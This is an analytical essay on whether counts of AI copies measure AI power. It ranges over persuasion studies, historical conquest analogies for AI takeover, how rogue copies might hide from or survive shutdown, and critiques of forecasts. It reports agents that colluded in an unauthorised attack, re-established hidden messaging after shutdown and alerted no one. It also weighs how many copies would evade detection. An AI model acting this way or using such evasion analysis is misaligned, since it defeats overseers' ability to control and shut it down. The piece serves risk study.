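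In this experiment, then, the AI won through speed. At the same pace and length, it was about as persuasive as the best people, so the result isn't evidence of superhuman skill with words. The researchers changed length and pace together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Several debaters drafting each reply together might have fitted in as many claims as the AI, in which case numbers could replace speed, but nobody tested this.

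Talking to a whole population would take little computing power. In the study, an AI wrote an average of about 2,500 tokens per conversation. One conversation with each of 100 million people would therefore take about 250 billion tokens, or little more than 1 percent of what OpenAI's chips could generate in a day in 2025. Even if hidden reasoning and reading the replies made each conversation take ten times as much computing power, the total would still be less than a fifth of a day's output. Access to people would limit the number of conversations long before the supply of copies did.

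Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. Platforms verify who their users are, and most people won't give a stranger 14 minutes, the median length of a conversation in the opinion studies. An AI that already talks to hundreds of millions of users would have an audience from the start, while one that had escaped with a few stolen servers would have to build one.

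The effects also faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the change produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, AI increased charitable donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Persuasion of this kind might swing a close vote or delay a decision to shut a system down, but a plan that relied on lasting loyalty would need repeated contact or some other hold over people.

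Recruiting an accomplice is a different task from moving an opinion by a few points. One suitable person may be enough, such as an engineer with access to a data centre, so the ability to choose that person and win their trust could matter more than the number of conversations. Karnofsky lists deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment as ways to recruit accomplices. The study tested none of these, and its subjects risked very little by changing their minds.

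Even with hundreds of copies available, the Hugging Face agents ran into limits set by humans. Some asked the owners of private datasets for access; a few received it, while others got no reply and had to look for another way in. One agent considered writing to a researcher and asked the others for consent, but dropped the idea after the group raised ethical objections.

### Running an economy and armed forces

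Controlling a country takes a lot of ordinary work in many places at once, such as running power stations, moving food, repairing machines and guarding buildings. Per-copy capability beyond the human level adds little to most of these jobs, and one fast copy can supervise many machines only while it stays in contact with them. Total throughput and the number of robots or cooperative people matter more.

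Those people can come from outside the group that takes power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, argues this from history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts. He was responding to the view that a group can take over the world only if it first has more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

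A common reply is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed its ruler. An epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor, and his sons then fought a civil war that was barely over when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, so it can't have been essential. But Afonso used well-armed ships to take a string of ports, which is much less than conquering an empire, so his case supports a weaker conclusion than the other two.

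The second reply is that local allies did most of the fighting. Kokotajlo accepts this, and puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. He sees it as part of the precedent, because a small group with better weapons, more experience of conquest and a good understanding of local rivalries could direct a much larger one. After the Aztec capital fell, Cortés sent largely native armies against neighbouring peoples. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo criticised what he called a simplistic model of military takeover, and said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

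If he is right, Cortés still needed numbers, but he could get them from local allies. The Tlaxcalans, his main allies, had fought the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to join him. Similarly, a few capable AI copies might not need millions more if they could exploit conflicts between governments, companies or factions. They would still need human cooperation, as the sceptics claim. They would have to find groups that wanted their help as badly as the Tlaxcalans wanted Cortés's, and that didn't see the AI as the greater threat.

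Successful conquerors are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico. The Spanish also had a secure home across the ocean that sent them more men, horses and weapons, whereas an AI would run in data centres that its opponents own. Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. They do show that the number of people on each side at the start of a conflict can be a poor guide to the outcome.

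### Surviving a shutdown

A small group of copies is easier to hide than a large one. NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, for an efficient model at 30 tokens a second, implies that ten million copies would draw at least 160 megawatts. That much power would take a large data centre, with an owner, a power contract and a high electricity bill. A thousand copies would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and could pass for an ordinary customer's rented servers.

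Each extra copy also increases the risk of a mistake. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per day of doing something that exposes the whole group. Ten copies would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 days unnoticed, while a thousand would have almost no chance. A more capable copy might make fewer such mistakes and might also recognise which actions would attract attention. While a group is hiding, then, being more capable helps it more than having more copies.

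Once someone finds the group, large numbers are an advantage, provided the copies are in different places. If all of them run on one set of servers, a single decision can stop them. If they run at 20 sites, and each site has a 10 percent chance of discovery in a given month, defenders will probably find at least one that month but are extremely unlikely to find them all. This assumes each discovery is independent, but copies of the same model may hide in the same way, and records at the first site could lead to the others.

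Both effects appeared in the OpenAI incident. On 4 July, before the runs that led to the main attack, agents used the shared software store so heavily that it stopped working. Ten agents would probably not have caused an outage. The outage led to a security investigation, and OpenAI replaced the store and erased an earlier message board. But it then started a new set of runs, and within about a day those agents had worked out how to exchange messages again.

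The 700 attackers were also fragile, because they were all running on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, apparently because something outside the group ended their runs. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. However, the agents' messages stayed on the board, and a later set of agents found it and adopted its system of signatures. A group can therefore recover from losing its members if its knowledge is stored elsewhere and someone keeps starting new copies.

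METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning copies that run without the developer's permission, but could not make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. Models have become more capable since, so they may soon be able to do that too.

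Karnofsky describes how a group might move from hiding to open resistance. Once human allies had found it a place safe from shutdown, it could grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Between hiding and open resistance, the group would be too large to stay hidden and too weak to defend itself. Speed would help by shortening the time between the first warning signs and the point at which a shutdown became dangerous. But purchases, construction and negotiations would slow the group down during this period.

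If Byrnes is right about hardware, an AI system could run on gaming PCs, which would make it much harder to eliminate. It could survive the closure of every large data centre, and defenders would have to search millions of ordinary computers to remove it, even though each might hold only one copy.

### Defenders' copies

People could use AI copies of their own to resist an AI takeover. One objection to Karnofsky's argument is that if many companies and governments have AI, each can keep the others in check. An escaped system with a thousand copies looks much less threatening if defenders have tens of millions of agents.

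A simple model of computer security shows how much the ratio matters. Suppose a system has F flaws, every copy on both sides is equally good at finding them, and defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. With a attacking copies and d defending ones, the chance that the attackers find at least one flaw first is

1 − (d / (a + d))^F

If defenders have 99 times as many copies and there are 10 flaws, the attackers have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding. With 100 flaws, the chance rises to 63 percent, because the attackers need only one flaw. Defenders would then need about 10,000 times as many copies to lower it to 1 percent. In this model, doubling the copies on both sides only changes how soon the contest ends.

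The advantage disappears if the attackers are more capable. If no defending copy can recognise a flaw, a million of them won't find it. Speed has a similar effect when people have to test and install repairs, because a fast attacker can use the flaw before they finish. But defenders can read the source code, disconnect machines, and run fewer systems so that an attack has less to reach.

All of this assumes that the copies defenders deploy are on the defenders' side. Karnofsky answers the balance-of-power objection by arguing that AI systems with goals different from people's might cooperate across companies and countries. In that case, he argues, the relevant comparison is between all AI systems and all people, and the copies that defenders had deployed would strengthen the attackers. Copies of one model are especially likely to share goals because they have the same training. Models from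 different developers may have less in common, which would make the objection stronger.

The July incident partly supports both sides. Agents from two OpenAI models worked together without anyone asking them to. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined the attack, and many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A few held back, including one that called the activity malicious. None of the agents in the published account tried to stop the others by alerting a person, though the investigators could not read every record closely.

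The investigation also depended on AI copies working for the defenders. Three people had six days at OpenAI to go through the records, most of which were very long, often millions of tokens each. They used about $400,000 worth of AI access, mostly for copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Those copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the copies had lied, but could not rule it out.

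Defenders who don't trust their best model could use many copies of an older one instead. They would depend on numbers to make up for lower capability, which works only if spotting an attack is much easier than planning one. An older model could probably notice hundreds of agents exchanging messages on a forbidden channel. It would have more trouble catching a single, more capable agent that did its assigned work well but hid one harmful change in it.

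## When a count of copies misleads, and in which direction

A count of copies overstates AI's power when each copy does less than a person would, or when the copies get in one another's way. It understates it when a copy can do things no person can. Denain and colleagues acknowledged both problems with their estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI. They expect the calculation to become more meaningful as AI takes on more kinds of work, but only as a lower limit on AI's economic impact, because AI will also do things no person can.

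### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If they ran all week, they worked as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of development speed due to AI, according to the system card, or safety report, it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

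One likely reason is that people still directed most of the work. Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). By August, 26 percent of the work had reached AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction and a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

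Amdahl's law shows how this could leave the overall pace below double. The index measures shares of work, not time, but suppose for illustration that the percentages were shares of the time development used to take. If the 26 percent now took no time and nothing else changed, development would go 1.35 times as fast. If the collaborative work, roughly another 64 percent, also went 1.5 times as fast, development would go 1.9 times as fast overall.

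The agents also have to wait for people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company, so agents that write more code may only lengthen the queue. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed just over a billion agent decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds for each of the 30,000 agents. During some of those gaps the agents may have been thinking, and during others waiting for tests to finish, but a count of running agents includes them either way.

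Much of the extra code may also have little value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges into its products, while the company's staff estimate that their own output rose about fourfold. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code.

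Even a real fourfold gain in productivity might not double the pace of progress. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If the pace of progress grows as a power of the labour that goes into it, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's an exponent of about 0.43. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times on Redwood's. Since both fall short of a doubling, the absence of one doesn't show which estimate is right.

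The fourfold figure is itself doubtful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The review, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

A doubling is a coarse test, too. A company that developed models 1.8 times as fast as before would fail it, but would finish a year's work in under seven months. The 26 percent figure is also imprecise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard way to measure how much of the work AI leads, and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risk.

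### Code that doesn't ship, and work that falls short

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software development in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. If both figures applied to the same projects, each release would contain about twice as much activity as before. Some of that activity may have been wasted. But developers may also have done useful work that a count of releases doesn't measure, such as making each release larger, tidying old code, or starting projects that weren't yet ready to release.

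Tests of finished work avoid part of this problem. Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, met its standard for employees. An earlier round used 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

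A score of 65 percent doesn't make a copy worth 65 percent of an employee. If an article takes an employee ten hours to write, and a copy's draft takes two hours to check and three to repair, the copy saves five hours. If the draft rests on a mistaken idea, the employee may have to start again, and ten more drafts with the same mistake won't help. But a draft that saves five hours gets the same verdict, "below the employee standard", as a useless one. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also too few to represent office work in general.

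Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real jobs. Benchmarks often contain only work that is easy to grade, and their designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Headcounts that use benchmark tasks to convert tokens into workers can therefore overstate the number of workers.

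The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with work by a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects. A client with a million copies would still get an unacceptable first attempt on about five projects in six.

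The best agent managed 2.5 percent when the benchmark was released, so the share has risen more than sixfold. A count of copies would not show that improvement, some of which may come from better agent software around the models rather than the models themselves.

Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that forecasts have overstated agents' progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents at OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 projected. Staff may have given agents vaguer or harder jobs as the models improved, which would hide some of their progress. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

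A large group of agents can still finish a large project. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. From an empty folder, they built a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and installer. If 1,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked about 192,000 hours, or 96 years of full-time work. If engineers would have needed 20 years of full-time work to do the same job, an hour of an agent's work was worth about a fifth of an hour of an engineer's. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the account of the experiment comes from Anthropic itself.

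### The growth that AI 2027 leaves out of its count

The opposite error is easiest to see in AI 2027, a forecast of how a leading company might use AI to do its own research during 2027.

| | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 | 2-fold |
| Tokens a second for each copy | 230 | 430 | 1.9-fold |
| Copies × speed, tokens a second | 69 million | 258 million | 3.7-fold |
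| Research progress, as a multiple of the human rate | 4 | 2,000 | 500-fold |

Even if every extra copy and every extra token counted in full, the number and speed of copies would explain only a 3.7-fold rise in progress, leaving a factor of more than 130 unexplained. The company also has about 5.4 times as many chips for experiments by the end of the year. Counting that increase in full still leaves a factor of about 25, and the usual formulas give extra chips a smaller effect.

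The forecast attributes most of the rise in the rate of progress to capability. Its copies start the year as superhuman programmers, become superhuman AI researchers in the third quarter and are superintelligent by the fourth. Between the third and fourth quarters, progress rises from 50 to 2,000 times the human rate, while the number of copies multiplied by their speed rises only 1.4-fold. The number of copies rises only from 500,000 to 600,000, so a count of copies alone would understate the change.

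These multipliers are assumptions, and nobody has observed anything like them. According to the forecast, its figures for how the company uses its chips depend heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. A multiplier of 2,000 is far above the ceiling of about 32 that the economists' formula gives if ρ is −0.2. The example shows how much a headcount could leave out if capability grew this quickly, but it isn't evidence that such growth will happen.

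The forecast's counts are inconsistent. The figures in its summary amount to 50 million human-speed workers, while those in its table amount to about 19 million at the same assumed human speed. Although this is a large gap for a headcount, it is small compared with the assumed gain from capability.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" includes all three quantities. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that by about 2027 the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In his January 2026 essay, he put the population at 50 million.

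It is unclear how much of the copies' speed the figure of 50 million already includes. If the figure is the number of people the copies are equivalent to, there could be five million copies running at ten times human speed, or 500,000 at a hundred times. If it is the number of copies, and each runs 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, they would be equivalent to between 500 million and 5 billion people.

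The range for speed also depends on what the copies are doing. Amodei based it on a model that could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. For a page of 500 words, that is about 63 times normal human reading speed and 29 times typing speed. The model's writing speed is only about four times the pace of human thought, using the earlier figure of 380 words a minute. These multiples don't measure how much sooner the model would finish a job.

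The number of copies is the easiest part of Amodei's "country of geniuses" to believe. At the efficiency NVIDIA reports, 50 million copies of an efficient open model, each writing 30 tokens a second, would need about 800 megawatts, which is within reach of a very large data centre. But those copies would not be geniuses, and the best current models still do not meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary employees. Whether the country arrives on Amodei's schedule depends mainly on capability, which the chips do not determine.

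The word "country" also suggests an organised population. Fifty million people in a real country have firms, courts and habits of working together, while copies need some other way to divide up jobs and settle disagreements. In a similar comparison reported by The Decoder, Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The two figures differ tenfold, and neither distinguishes the gain due to more agents from the gain due to better ones.

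### Correcting one count

The low end of Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2027 is 33 million agents running at once. Suppose they all work on one research problem that 30,000 people would otherwise work on. Before any corrections, that is 1,100 times as many researchers.

The parallel exponent, λ, reduces this first. With 1,100 times as many researchers, progress is 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4 and about 135 times as fast if λ is 0.7.

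GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would need between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours for such a task, so it would work at between 1.8 and 0.18 times human speed. If the agent works 168 hours a week and a person works 40, those figures rise to about 7.6 and 0.76.

| Pace compared with 30,000 people | Speed factor 0.76 | Speed factor 7.6 |
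|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | about 12 | about 120 |
| λ = 0.7 | about 100 | about 1,000 |

The four answers differ by a factor of about 80, and only the most favourable combination comes close to the plain count of 1,100. All of them assume that the agents are as capable as the people, can do every part of the job and make no harmful shared mistakes.

The assumption about capability can matter more than either correction. Suppose the agents cannot do a tenth of the work, and people have to do that part at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, the lowest estimate of the research speedup then falls from 12 to about 6, and the highest from 1,000 to about 10. Different assumptions about λ and speed now change the result by less than a factor of two. If the agents can instead do everything, and their greater ability makes research another ten times as fast, the range becomes 120 to 10,000.

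The answer also depends on how many of the agents work on the problem. If only 30,000 did, the number Anthropic was running in August, there would be as many agents as people, so the parallel exponent would make no difference. The pace would be between 0.76 and 7.6 times the human pace.

### What scarce compute limits

If chips are scarce, a developer may be able to run only a modest number of copies of its best model. The scarcity limits the danger from a given model, because the chips limit the number of copies and their speed together, but it doesn't limit what a better model can do with the same number of tokens.

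OpenAI's recent models illustrate the difference. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. If cost were exactly proportional to computing, the same chips could do three to seven times as much of this work at higher quality.

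The real gain in computing is probably smaller, because OpenAI also cut its prices. Token use gives a more cautious estimate. On OpenAI's own test of complex projects, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22 percent fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra and scored 6.2 points higher. If each token takes as much computing as before, the same chips could complete about 28 percent more of these projects. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models.

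An improvement like this can even reduce the number of agents. A company that needed 30,000 agents to keep up with its work would need only about 23,400 if each job took 22 percent fewer tokens at the same speed. An outsider who measured danger by the number of agents would conclude that the company had become less dangerous, although its models had improved.

Scarce compute can still hold back capability indirectly, because developers need chips to build better models. In AI 2027's forecast for late 2027, running the AI researchers takes only 6 percent of the leading company's compute, while experiments take 35 percent and training and synthetic data take 42 percent. The company doesn't run more researchers because they would have too few chips for their experiments. Limiting the company's total chips would therefore slow progress toward better models much more than limiting only the number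 of copies it could run, unless the limit on copies left too few to do the research.

A chip shortage at one developer also doesn't mean that chips are scarce everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Scarcity would keep an escaped or stolen model off the remaining chips only if their owners were already using them to capacity.

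Differences between countries may also matter for less time than the number of chips suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If the thirteenfold yearly fall in the price of AI performance came entirely from needing less compute, and the smaller site had access to the same improvements, then about a year from now it could do what the larger one can do today. The larger site would probably be running something better by then, so the smaller one would still be behind, but it would have reached a level of capability that its shortage of chips had seemed to rule out.

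Limits on compute would help most against a takeover that needed tens of millions of copies for months, for example to run factories and public services. They would do little to stop an intrusion that a thousand sufficiently capable copies could carry out.
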